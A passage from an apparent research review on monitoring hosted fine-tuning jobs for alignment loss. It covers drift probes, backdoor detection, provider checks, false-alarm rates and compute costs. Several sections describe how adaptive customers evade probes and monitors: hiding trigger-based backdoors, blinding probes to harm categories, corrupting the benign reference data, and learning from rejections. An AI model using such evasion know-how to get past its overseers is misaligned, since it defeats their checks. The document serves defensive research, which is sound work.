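These tests were mild. None of them searched for data that lowered CANARY's score, as an adaptive customer would. The tone rewrites test the filter on the kind of change it was designed to ignore. Adding noise to the updates requires control of the training code, which a hosted customer doesn't have.

LoRA weakened detection the most, though it is hardly an attack on a hosted service. Parekh calls it a "self-defeating evasion strategy", arguing that a small adapter also limits how much lasting harm a customer can implant. But Parekh reports no rates of harmful answers for these models, and Drake and Eberstadt's smallest LoRA job misaligned the model far more than full fine-tuning on the same data did.

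### Behaviour that the probe prompts never trigger

A customer may not need to evade the statistic if the provider's prompts don't elicit the harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Without a defence, 3.2% of its answers were harmful when the trigger was absent and 65.7% when it was present. A provider that tested this model on harmful questions without the trigger would have passed it.

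A statistic computed from hidden states on prompts without the trigger can't reveal a backdoor if those states look like a harmless job's. More prompts help only if some of them come near the trigger. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words is one of a trillion possibilities, so a thousand random guesses would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including it.

The safety anchors kept the triggered rate to 4.7%, even though the anchor questions contained no trigger. This is encouraging for the defence, but it does not show that a monitor using the same questions would have detected any change in the undefended model.

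In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to find hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but it has no examples of the hidden behaviour to learn from. They then run a wider set of prompts through both models and look for prompts where the hidden states still differ.

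One of the suspect models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sorted their test prompts into 518 groups by topic, and the Harry Potter group stood out, although none of its prompts met the exact condition. The signal appeared within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable, so the method might also be useful while a fine-tuning job is running.

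In the next test, an attacker who knew the method controlled the data, the objective and the optimisation. Before the attacker tried to hide, the backdoor fired every time it should have, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. In six attempts at hiding, the backdoor fired only 13% to 48% of the time, and the group ranked between 9th and 86th. According to the abstract, the attack fails to suppress detection without sacrificing the behaviour.

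This seems too generous. In five of the six attempts, the group dropped out of the top ten, which Haselhorst and colleagues treat as the short list a defender would read. In the attempt where the backdoor still fired 48% of the time, the group ranked 31st and its score fell just below the paper's threshold for the top 5%. A customer who can resend a request may accept a backdoor that works half the time. This example does show a trade-off between hiding the backdoor and keeping it working, but it covers only one backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

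They also don't expect the method to find a meaningless trigger, such as an arbitrary string, from general prompts, because such a trigger has no related topics that would stand out. A host could again search the customer's file for the trigger.

Providers can also keep reading hidden states after release, when customers must use the trigger to benefit from it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* trained one probe, a linear classifier, on hidden states from several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The probe detected 99.5% of harmful requests in a cipher family absent from its training data. However, all the ciphered test requests were harmful, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise ciphers. The paper also includes no adaptive attacks.

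### Fixed and refitted probes

Models can learn to evade fixed activation monitors. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped flagging harmful answers even though the models kept giving them. A newly fitted probe could still recover the signal from the hidden states, but it was no longer where the original probe measured it.

Probes can also become less reliable when nobody is trying to evade them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* trained probes on two models, then tested the frozen probes after various updates to the models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, compared with at most about 3% after updates that only reduced the weights' numerical precision. Across all updates, a drop this large occurred in 8% of cases for probes that separate safe requests from unsafe ones that resemble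 them, 36% for harmfulness probes, and 57% for probes that detect personal information.

Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. Mapping the new model's hidden states back to the old model's did too, and it requires only unlabelled prompts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such a map restored probes in all nine cases tested, and concludes that anyone monitoring a model in training needs an explicit recalibration procedure. Recovery isn't always complete. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over a training run on coding tasks, and the score still fell to 0.792 when the probe was refitted at each checkpoint.

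Even a probe that ranks prompts well can have the wrong alarm threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a related public release. The false positive rate rose to as much as 15%. In another case, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18 cases, so a provider that checked only the AUROC would have missed both problems. Mapping hidden states back to the old model often left the false positive rate well off target, so the threshold must be corrected separately.

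A high score from a refitted probe, however, is no evidence that alignment has survived. A probe refitted to separate harmful from harmless requests shows whether the model still represents the difference, but a model can recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Guo and colleagues found something close to this in their weakened models, whose middle layers still carried the refusal signal.

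A refitted probe can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In one comparison in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a fixed probe and a refitted probe both scored perfectly on validation data, but on the same new cases the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A provider that refits should keep running the fixed probe alongside the new one and investigate when they disagree. Their disagreement also measures drift and, like the other drift measures, needs a benign reference.

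### Secret prompts and rotating statistics

Keeping the probe prompts secret takes little effort, and some evidence suggests that it helps. In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, an attacker who controlled the model update tried to blind a probe to one category of harm at a time. This worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, without being caught by either a check on the AUROC or an estimate of the false positive rate. A separate check, on labelled harmful prompts that the attacker had not used, flagged every successful attempt. But Shire and Kim added this check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it.

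Keeping the test prompts secret protects best against a customer who has prepared a training file to look safe on known questions. It does little against arbitrary triggers, because a prompt that lacks the trigger is equally uninformative whether it is secret or public.

Hosts also need to protect the reference data. In Shire and Kim's tests, resetting a threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the false positive rate. But when an attacker replaced 1% of those prompts with chosen harmful ones, the new threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Customers' own jobs would make the most realistic benign reference, but they are also the part of it that a customer could most easily corrupt.

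A provider could also vary the statistic by choosing a few harmfulness directions at random for each job, so that a customer who had planned around one direction would often face another. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* fitted one such direction, removed it from the hidden states, fitted another, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 directions all separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, so a provider would have many to choose from. Random choice would not help if harmful training could avoid all of them at once, which the paper did not test.

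*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to monitoring prompts sent to a finished model. This principle from cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a key. Here the key is a secret random direction, and the provider trains the model so that its hidden states line up with that direction whenever it gives a harmful answer. At a 1% false positive rate, attackers who knew the method evaded each ordinary monitor at least 79% of the time. Using the secret direction cut the evasion rate by more than half.

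The secret direction still missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers from attacks that made no use of the monitor. It is also unclear whether it would work after a customer fine-tunes the model, since fine-tuning could move the hidden states away from it. Aremu and colleagues assume that attackers get no feedback from the monitor, but a hosted customer usually finds out whether a job was blocked. A customer could submit many slightly different files and learn from the refusals, so a provider that relies on secrecy would also need to limit repeated attempts and change its prompts and directions between them.

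## Evidence from published fine-tunes and from the checks providers run

In the laboratory trials, researchers chose the training data and knew which jobs were harmful, whereas a host receives files from strangers with many different purposes. No host appears to have published a trial of drift monitoring on its customers' jobs, so the nearest evidence comes from fine-tuned models posted online and from what hosts disclose about the checks they run.

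### A survey of 20 published models

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined 20 models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Eight derive from Llama-3.2-1B, and four each from Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. Nine of the 20 are meant for writing code, calling software tools or moderating content, and the makers of several others deliberately removed the model's refusals.

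Han and Takahashi estimated each model's refusal direction at one middle layer. They then computed the cosine between this direction and that of the family's instruct model, the aligned version that the developer released. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same.

A model's decline is measured as the average fall in four scores compared with the instruct model. The scores, each out of 100, combine results from 15 public benchmarks. They cover refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, answering harmless requests that look risky, and general knowledge and reasoning.

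Among the eight Llama-3.2-1B models, the cosine ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but was only loosely related to decline. The rank correlation in that family was −0.45, meaning that models whose direction had turned further tended to decline more. It was −0.23 across the 12 smallest models and no stronger than about 0.3 across all 20, where significance at the 5% level requires about 0.45. Han and Takahashi conclude that teams should not use this kind of geometry to decide whether to put a model into use, and should test its behaviour instead.

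Individual models show how a rule based on the cosine would go wrong. A negative number in the last two columns is an improvement:

| Model | Purpose of training | Cosine | Fall in safety score | Average fall in all four |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama 1B) | Safe conversation | 0.18 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| hh_harmful (Llama 8B) | Instructions, from "harm data" | 0.21 | −3.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling tools | 0.71 | −18.5 | 0.9 |
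| LeetCoder (Llama 8B) | Writing code | 0.95 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen 1.7B) | Writing code | 0.97 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Abliterated (Llama 1B) | Removing refusals | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The two coding models' safety scores fell by more than 13 points, though their refusal directions hardly rotated. The tool-calling model's refusal direction rotated much further, yet its safety score rose. Its score for answering harmless requests fell by 30 points, so it seems to have become more reluctant to answer in general.

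The safety score fell by more than five points in six of the 20 models, which a provider might count as dangerous, though that threshold is arbitrary. Blocking every model with a cosine below 0.9 would catch four of those six and also block five of the other 14. Ranking the models by cosine gives an AUROC of 0.74, which could be due to chance with so few models.

### How the survey differs from the controlled trials

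Some of the weakness comes from how Han and Takahashi define decline. General knowledge and reasoning fell by more than nine points on average in both small families, and there is little reason to expect a refusal direction to track that. Using the safety score alone instead of the four-score average strengthens the rank correlation among the Llama-3.2-1B models to about −0.8. Among the other 12 models, though, the correlation is about +0.4, meaning that models whose direction had turned further were, if anything, safer.

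The models also had different starting points. One of the three Llama-3.2-1B models with the lowest cosines is the base model, from before instruction tuning, which Han and Takahashi count among the fine-tunes. In all three, the weights at the measured layer differ from the instruct model's by 18.3%, while no other model in the family differs by more than 3.8%. This suggests that the other two were fine-tuned from the base model. If so, their training did not remove the instruct model's refusals, because the base model never had them. Without these three, the family's cosines range only from 0.86 to 1.00. A host knows which model each job started from, so it would not mix the two groups.

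Another limitation of Han and Takahashi's survey is that they read one direction at one layer. They read the hidden states of a "jailbreak" version of Qwen3.5-27B at layer 28, but its maker had trained only layers 48 to 63, so the cosine had to be 1.00 whatever the model learned. For several other models, choosing a different layer or averaging over more tokens changed the cosine by about 0.5, although the model's behaviour was the same. The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* measures movement along seven fixed directions, so the survey does not test it.

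The behaviour labels are noisy too. Three language models judged each answer, and in a check of about 276,000 answers, all three agreed on only 22.4%. Random errors in the labels would make even a good detector look less accurate than it is. Every model tested also received a system prompt with instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some weakening of refusals.

Han and Takahashi could see only the finished models and what their makers chose to write about them. This information can be hard to interpret. For example, two of the 20 models were fine-tuned on the same dataset of "harm data", but one's safety score fell by 2.7 points and the other's rose by 3.3. A fine-tuning host, by contrast, has the training file and every checkpoint.

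The survey also can't show how often published models lose alignment, because of how Han and Takahashi chose the models. They started from 2,688 small models, kept those whose descriptions mentioned training or safety, and picked a varied set by hand. Among the models they picked, average safety fell by 4.9 points in the Llama-3.2-1B family and 2.3 in the Qwen3.5-27B family, and rose slightly in the other two families.

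The survey is therefore good evidence against the simple rule of re-estimating the refusal direction after training and blocking the model if the direction has rotated. It also suggests that laboratory results may not carry over to published fine-tunes. *RefusalGuard* found a correlation of 0.99 between rotation and harmful answers within a single run, but no similar correlation appears across models that people trained for their own reasons.

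Han and Takahashi propose a repair that they apply to every fine-tune in a model family, without first detecting alignment loss. They extract a direction from the family's instruct model and use it to make a small weight change that strengthens refusal. On the Llama-3.2-1B models, this raised the safety score by 8.5 points on average and lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 2.1. On the Qwen3.5-27B models, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 7.6. A host could offer this repair instead of rejecting a flagged job, though some customers would find that their model now refuses harmless requests.

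### The checks that hosts describe

Egler and colleagues, who built the auditing agent, list three ways a host can intervene without changing the training itself: filtering the training file, testing the finished model, and moderating its use.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The service screens the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and checks the answers for the same kinds of content. If the rate of harmful content is above the acceptable level, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training. Customers can't change the thresholds.

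Microsoft logs only whether a fine-tuned model is deployable and doesn't store training data for these evaluations. A drift monitor would need records from many harmless jobs as a baseline, so a host with this policy would have to start keeping those records or run the baseline jobs itself.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* states that the company tests all fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including hate, propaganda, instructions for crimes, encouragement of self-harm, and sexual content involving minors. No category specifically covers deception or power-seeking, which matter for emergent misalignment, though a misaligned model might still fail by recommending violence or giving dangerous advice.

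When a model fails, OpenAI and Microsoft both tell the customer which categories it failed, and OpenAI suggests using this to decide what to fix in the data. This helps honest customers, but it also shows adaptive ones which part of the test they still need to get past. A host that added a hidden-state monitor would have to decide whether to explain its alarms in the same way.

A Microsoft customer can pause a running job, and the service then creates a deployable checkpoint after completing its safety evaluations. This is the closest documented step to a safety check during training, but it happens only when the customer asks for it. Microsoft also keeps the three most recent checkpoints available for deployment, so a provider that uses drift to decide on release should score all three. An earlier checkpoint could have lost alignment even if the last one looks normal.

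In August 2025, Microsoft introduced automatic evaluations at each checkpoint of reinforcement fine-tuning jobs so that customers could follow their progress. In these jobs, a grader scores the model's answers and training rewards the good ones. The evaluations measure performance on the customer's task rather than safety, but they show that a host can take extra measurements during a job.

Another host, Together AI, records the training loss, learning rate and gradient size of every job, according to its *Monitor a fine-tuning job*. For jobs that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, it also records the KL divergence from a reference model, which measures drift in outputs rather than hidden states. This measurement is meant to help customers follow their training, not to detect alignment loss.

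Microsoft, OpenAI and Together AI do not mention hidden-state monitoring in this documentation. They may still use it, since a host has good reason to keep such a monitor secret from customers who might adapt to evade it. But there are no disclosed results from practice to compare with the laboratory error rates.

### What data screening misses

Screening the file is the only one of these checks that can stop a harmful job before it uses any training compute. However, it checks what the examples look like, while alignment loss depends on how training on them changes the model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

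Testing the finished model does not fully make up for this. Egler and colleagues point out that a customer can submit an innocuous-looking file that produces a model which behaves well until it meets a trigger only the customer knows. The file and the model then both pass their checks, and a hidden-state monitor could miss the backdoor too. Such a monitor is more useful when a model has changed in ordinary conversations but its answers rarely show the change, as in Kaplan's experiments with a model that reasoned before answering.

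### Rejected customers

Customers also report false alarms from the existing checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. When the model began to fail the safety tests, the customer reran an older dataset that had passed, with the same seed and settings, and that failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

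The thread contains no explanation of what went wrong. The two models had the same data, seed and settings and should have been almost identical, so the most likely cause is a change in the test, its threshold or the underlying service. A provider using drift could have the same kind of failure, for example after it updated a base model without rebuilding the benign reference. As a precaution, it could keep a set of jobs with known outcomes and rerun them before each change to the monitor.

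Other complaints concern the screening of training files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer had run a dataset through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. OpenAI still rejected the file as unsafe for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it had accepted the same data for GPT-3.5. The customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* had nearly the same experience and asked whether there was a hidden limit on the total risk of a file. OpenAI's rejection message gives two possible reasons, that too many examples violate its policies or that the file is meant to produce outputs that do. OpenAI can use the second reason to reject a file even if every line looks acceptable on its own.

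Sometimes the screen correctly flags content but blocks a legitimate job. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Microsoft's screen had stopped an organisation from training a classifier because the data included violent examples, which the classifier needed. The organisation had Microsoft's approval to change the content filters on deployed models, but the training check still blocked the file. Teaching a model to label violent text need not make it more willing to help with violence, and measuring the model itself could in principle show whether it had. None of the trials of hidden-state monitors included a job of this kind, so one would be a useful addition to a benign reference.

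We can't estimate a false positive rate from these reports, because people whose jobs go through have no reason to post, nobody outside the company has checked the rejected files, and a customer with bad intentions would make the same complaint as an honest one. The reports do show how false alarms can hurt customers. As one wrote in *Fine-tuning blocked*, someone can spend time and money on a dataset and then have it rejected a month later.

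### Where hosted fine-tuning continues

Much of the evidence on real services concerns OpenAI, which is ending self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026. On 2 July 2026 it cut off organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working only until their base models are shut down, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions will happen on 14 January 2027.

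Microsoft is still expanding its fine-tuning service. In February 2026, it extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In April, Microsoft (2026) made training for the reasoning model o4-mini available from more than 13 regions. Its list of models in May also included the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-5 for selected customers, and four open models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Together AI still offered fine-tuning in October.

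Open models let an adaptive customer practice evading a monitor in private, but they also make outside research easier. Anyone can build a benign reference for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and test a monitor on that model, whereas only a company with access to GPT-4.1's hidden states can do so for GPT-4.1.

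## Calculating false alarms and compute at a provider's scale

Most trials measure a detector's error rate per checkpoint, but a provider stops or releases whole jobs and may run thousands of them. An error rate that looks small in a trial can therefore lead the provider to wrongly reject hundreds of customers.

### From checkpoints to jobs

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of safe checkpoints and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one of a harmless job's 13 checkpoints is 1 − 0.98¹³, or 23%. A three-sigma chart flags 3.5% of harmless jobs if it has both an upper and a lower limit, and 1.7% if it has only an upper limit.

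Errors within a job are seldom independent, but for any pattern of errors,

share of harmless jobs flagged = (false alarms per harmless job) / (false alarms per flagged job)

where both quantities on the right are averages. At 2% per checkpoint, a harmless job has 0.26 false alarms on average. If each flagged job has four of them, the detector flags 6.5% of harmless jobs. The share is 2% if a flagged job sets off the alarm at all 13 checkpoints, and 26% if it does so only once. A checkpoint rate alone thus leaves a wide range of possible job rates, and a provider has to count whole jobs to narrow it.

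In the main held-out test in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the monitor flagged 2% of safe checkpoints but none of the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout. This is encouraging but weak evidence that few safe jobs would trigger false alarms. If 22% of safe jobs did, 12 independent runs would still produce no alarm 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate per safe job is 22%. All 12 runs also used the same dataset of number sequences, on four models with three random seeds each. Counting only the four models as independent raises the bound to 53%.

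The matched sports experiment adds 12 harmless runs, bringing the total to 24. At most two of the added runs set off an alarm. The upper bound on the false alarm rate per job would be 24% with two alarms in the 24 runs and 12% with none. To show that its rate is below 1%, a provider would need about 300 harmless jobs without an alarm.

A single false alarm can also end a harmless job early if the provider stops jobs at the first alarm. In the long harmless runs, the step-aware alarm flagged only 2.8% of Gemma's checkpoints, but it first went off at step 50 of 626, with most of the training still to do.

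### How rare dangerous jobs are

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 20 of them are dangerous. The auditing agent built by Egler and colleagues detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. At those rates, it would catch about 11 of the 20 dangerous jobs and flag about 100 harmless ones, so nine out of ten alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.11%.

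The figure of 20 is a guess, since no host appears to have published how many of its jobs lose alignment. The result depends heavily on it:

| Dangerous jobs in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 20 | 11 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 112 | 98 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

Deliberate attacks are presumably rare, so they belong near the top of the table. Lost refusals may be common enough to belong near the bottom, because ordinary data can cause them. Alarms for lost refusals could therefore be correct much more often than alarms for attacks, though most of the customers flagged for lost refusals would have done nothing wrong.

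With a different set of tools, the same agent caught 45.3% of attacks and raised no false alarms in 100 audits of harmless models. Even if those audits were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms in 9,980 harmless jobs.

### Thresholds for different groups of customers

With a single drift threshold, false alarms fall disproportionately on customers with unusual jobs. Suppose 9,000 harmless jobs are in common languages and 1,000 are in rare ones, and that the rare-language jobs drift one standard deviation further on average. A threshold that flags 1% of the first group flags 9.2% of the second. Each group then has about 90 false alarms, although the first is nine times the size of the second.

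Setting a separate threshold for each group would equalise the false alarm rates, but each threshold needs its own reference set of benign jobs. With the rank method, a job can't reach a p-value of 1% unless the reference set contains at least 99 jobs. Splitting customers by base model, training method, job length and language quickly produces groups with too few jobs to set a threshold. An adaptive customer might also try to get into the group with the loosest threshold, for example by adding some text in a rare language. It seems safer to define groups by things the provider controls or can measure, such as the base model and the number of updates.

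Groups can also differ in how often their jobs are dangerous. If one in 100 jobs from new accounts is dangerous, 36% of alarms on those jobs will be correct at the agent's error rates. If one in 10,000 jobs from established customers is dangerous, 0.6% of alarms on theirs will be correct. A provider could reasonably respond to the two kinds of alarm differently, perhaps by pausing a new account's job but letting an established customer's job continue during testing. Honest new customers would then face more interruptions.

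### Controlling errors across many jobs

Even a chart with an average run length of 5,000 checkpoints would raise about 26 false alarms over 10,000 jobs, because those jobs have 130,000 checkpoints in total.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Kalinke and colleagues suggest it for repeated tests within one data stream and note that it is often conservative. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 10,000 jobs to 5%, a provider would flag a job only if its p-value were at most 0.000005. The rank method needs about 200,000 reference jobs to produce a p-value that small.

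A provider can probably accept some false alarms if enough of its alarms are correct. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of alarms that are false to a level q, which the provider chooses. The provider sorts the p-values of m jobs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k jobs. With m = 10,000, q = 50% and 22 flagged jobs, the cut-off is 22 × 0.5/10,000, or 0.0011. This matches the 0.11% calculated above, and the rank method can produce p-values this small with just over 900 reference jobs.

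None of those reference jobs can be dangerous. If a provider used 909 unchecked customer jobs and 0.2% of jobs were dangerous, about two of the 909 would be dangerous. A new job that drifted less than those two would have a p-value of at least 3/910, or 0.0033, which is three times the cut-off. With a cut-off this strict, a couple of undetected attacks in the reference set could hide every attack that causes less drift than they did.

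The procedure also needs a batch of finished jobs, but jobs arrive one at a time. Online versions start with an allowance for errors, use part of it on each job, and add some back after each alarm. For drift during training, the p-value should be calculated from a job's highest score over all its checkpoints, so that each job counts as one test.

### The cost of stopping a harmless job

With 11 true alarms and 100 false ones, stopping every flagged job makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model does at least nine times as much harm as stopping a harmless job. Releasing a model that helps with weapons surely does that much harm, but releasing one that refuses slightly less often than before may not.

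The direct cost of false alarms is small. Egler and colleagues paid OpenAI an average of $120 per fine-tuning job. At that price, refunding 100 harmless jobs would cost $12,000, or 1% of the revenue from 10,000 jobs. A refund doesn't compensate the customer for the delay or the work of preparing the data, and a customer whose job fails twice may switch to another host.

A provider can reduce all these losses by pausing a flagged job instead of ending it. If it saves the weights and optimiser state, it can resume training from the same point after further tests, and a customer whose job is harmless loses only the time the tests take.

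### Compute during a job

Nghiem and colleagues list the operations each method needs at a checkpoint, but not the hours or dollars. Their monitor needs one forward pass over the probe prompts, seven projections and one call to the regressor. The behavioural test also needs a forward pass over its own questions, then generates every answer and sends it to a judge.

For example, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each takes 2,000 training passes, or 400,000 tokens. The provider also runs 115 prompts of 30 tokens each through the model at each of 13 checkpoints, for a total of 44,850 tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. Full fine-tuning takes about six because it also computes gradients, and LoRA takes about four because it needs no gradients for the frozen weights.

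The behavioural test in the trait-space study has 72 questions with answers of up to 600 tokens. If every answer reached that length, the shares of training compute would be:

| Work | Tokens | Compared with full fine-tuning | Compared with LoRA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drift monitor, 13 checkpoints | 44,850 | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Behavioural test, finished model only | 43,200 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Behavioural test, 13 checkpoints | 561,600 | 47% | 70% |

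The last two rows leave out the judge, which grades each answer twice, adding 144 calls for one test and 1,872 for 13. These rows also understate hardware time, because generating text is slow.

The drift monitor takes much less computation than repeated behavioural tests, but about as much as testing the finished model once. Hosts such as OpenAI and Microsoft already run a test at the end, so drift monitoring would add to the computation they already do. The benefit would be an earlier alarm, or one that catches changes that don't appear in the model's answers.

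The monitor's share could be lower in practice. Kaczér and colleagues assume that training takes nine times as much compute time as a forward pass, since it uses the hardware less efficiently, and with that ratio the monitor adds 1.2% to training. The provider can also stop each forward pass at the layer it reads. For Llama, the trait monitor reads layer 14 of 32, so stopping there would save more than half the compute. If a job were ten times as long but had the same 13 checkpoints, the monitor would add a tenth as much compute relative to training.

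The statistics take very little compute. The work of computing MMD grows with the square of the sample size, but 115 vectors on each side need about 26,000 comparisons. With 4,096 numbers per vector, that is roughly 300 million operations per checkpoint, compared with 55 trillion for the forward passes. A permutation test can reuse the same comparisons.

### Calibration and storage

For each model, Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 12 training runs with 156 checkpoints in total. Labelling these checkpoints took 11,232 generated answers and twice as many calls to the judge. On the assumptions above, calibrating one model takes about as much compute as 18 to 20 customer jobs, which is negligible when spread over 10,000 jobs.

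Setting a strict threshold per job would take just over 900 harmless reference jobs, which would need nearly 50 times as much compute as the calibration runs. A provider could avoid this extra compute by using customers' jobs as the reference, but those might include undetected attacks.

A provider would have to repeat the calibration for each base model, and probably for LoRA and full fine-tuning separately. Five base models and two training methods would need 120 calibration runs. The provider also needs to recalibrate if it edits the system prompts that define the seven traits, even if the model is the same. When GPT-4.1 reworded these prompts, the monitor's AUROC hardly changed, but the share of dangerous checkpoints it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. When the team used three of the five system prompts on each side, the false positive rate rose from 2.0% to an average of 5.6%.

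Hidden states take up little space. At two bytes per number, 115 vectors from one layer take up 0.9 megabytes. For 13 checkpoints this comes to 12 megabytes per job, or about 120 gigabytes for 10,000 jobs. Storing all 32 layers for those jobs would take 3.9 terabytes.

Storing the saved weights can be a bigger problem. A LoRA adapter of the size used in the trait-space study takes about 14 megabytes for Llama-3.1-8B, but a fully fine-tuned copy takes 16 gigabytes, so 13 checkpoints would take 208 gigabytes. The provider can avoid most of this storage by keeping only the latest checkpoint that set off no alarm and deleting the others after reading their hidden states.

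### Drift as a trigger for behavioural tests

Measuring drift takes little compute, but the results are often misleading, so a provider could use drift to choose which jobs to examine more closely. Nghiem and colleagues recommend their monitor for this purpose. Suppose a loose drift threshold catches 90% of dangerous jobs and flags 5% of harmless ones, and an auditing agent with the error rates above then examines every flagged job.

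| | Dangerous jobs | Harmless jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| All jobs | 20 | 9,980 |
| Flagged by drift | 18 | 499 |
| Also flagged by the agent | 10 | 5 |

Two-thirds of the final alarms are correct, compared with a tenth when the agent audits every job. The provider runs 517 audits instead of 10,000 and catches about one fewer dangerous job. The simplest audits cost about $1 each but detected only 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. To detect 56.2%, the agent needed more tools and therefore a higher budget per audit, which is easier to afford for 517 jobs.

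The calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but both may wrongly flag the same unusual jobs. The agent gave some high risk scores to a harmless model trained on Kashmiri text, and a rare language could well cause unusual drift too. In the worst case, all 100 harmless jobs that the agent would flag are among the 499, and the drift stage removes none of the false alarms.

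A provider should apply a clean second-stage result only to the checkpoint tested. All five false alarms in the trait monitor's main test came from runs that later became dangerous. A behavioural test at the time of the alarm would have found those runs safe, and a provider that then stopped monitoring would have released a misaligned model.

**The choice of questions also matters.** Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained partly on insecure code can pass the usual questions and still misbehave when asked to answer in the form of a Python string. A provider that relies on the usual questions could therefore dismiss a correct drift alarm. A better second stage would use topics and formats from the customer's own file, as the auditing agent can.

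If the second stage confirms the alarm, returning to a checkpoint from before the alarm seems safer than trying to repair the model with further training on good conversations, provided the checkpoint passes the adapted tests. Further training may only hide the damage. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 good conversations. Some still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the code data, even though they passed the usual tests.

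### Safeguards that need no alarm

A provider could instead change how it trains every job, so that fewer of them become dangerous in the first place. Kaczér and colleagues compared several safeguards of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B, using insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice:

- A KL penalty discourages the model from changing its output probabilities on the training data.
- A distance penalty discourages movement of the hidden states.
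- Preventive steering adds an "evil" persona vector to the hidden states during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn that trait, and removes it afterwards.
- An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, with a similar aim.
- Interleaving mixes safe examples into the customer's data.

They also checked whether the safeguards interfered with harmless jobs. One redefined arithmetic symbols, for instance by swapping plus and times, and another used reinforcement learning to teach mathematics to a smaller model.

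| Safeguard | Misaligned answers, average of four datasets | Redefined arithmetic, correct | Mathematics, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.8% | 34.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% | 87.7% |
| Distance penalty | 18.8% | 34.0% | not tested |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 35.3% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 35.6% | 91.0% |
| 5% random safe examples | 2.2% | 33.9% | 91.3% |
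| 5% selected safe examples | 1.0% | 35.7% | not tested |

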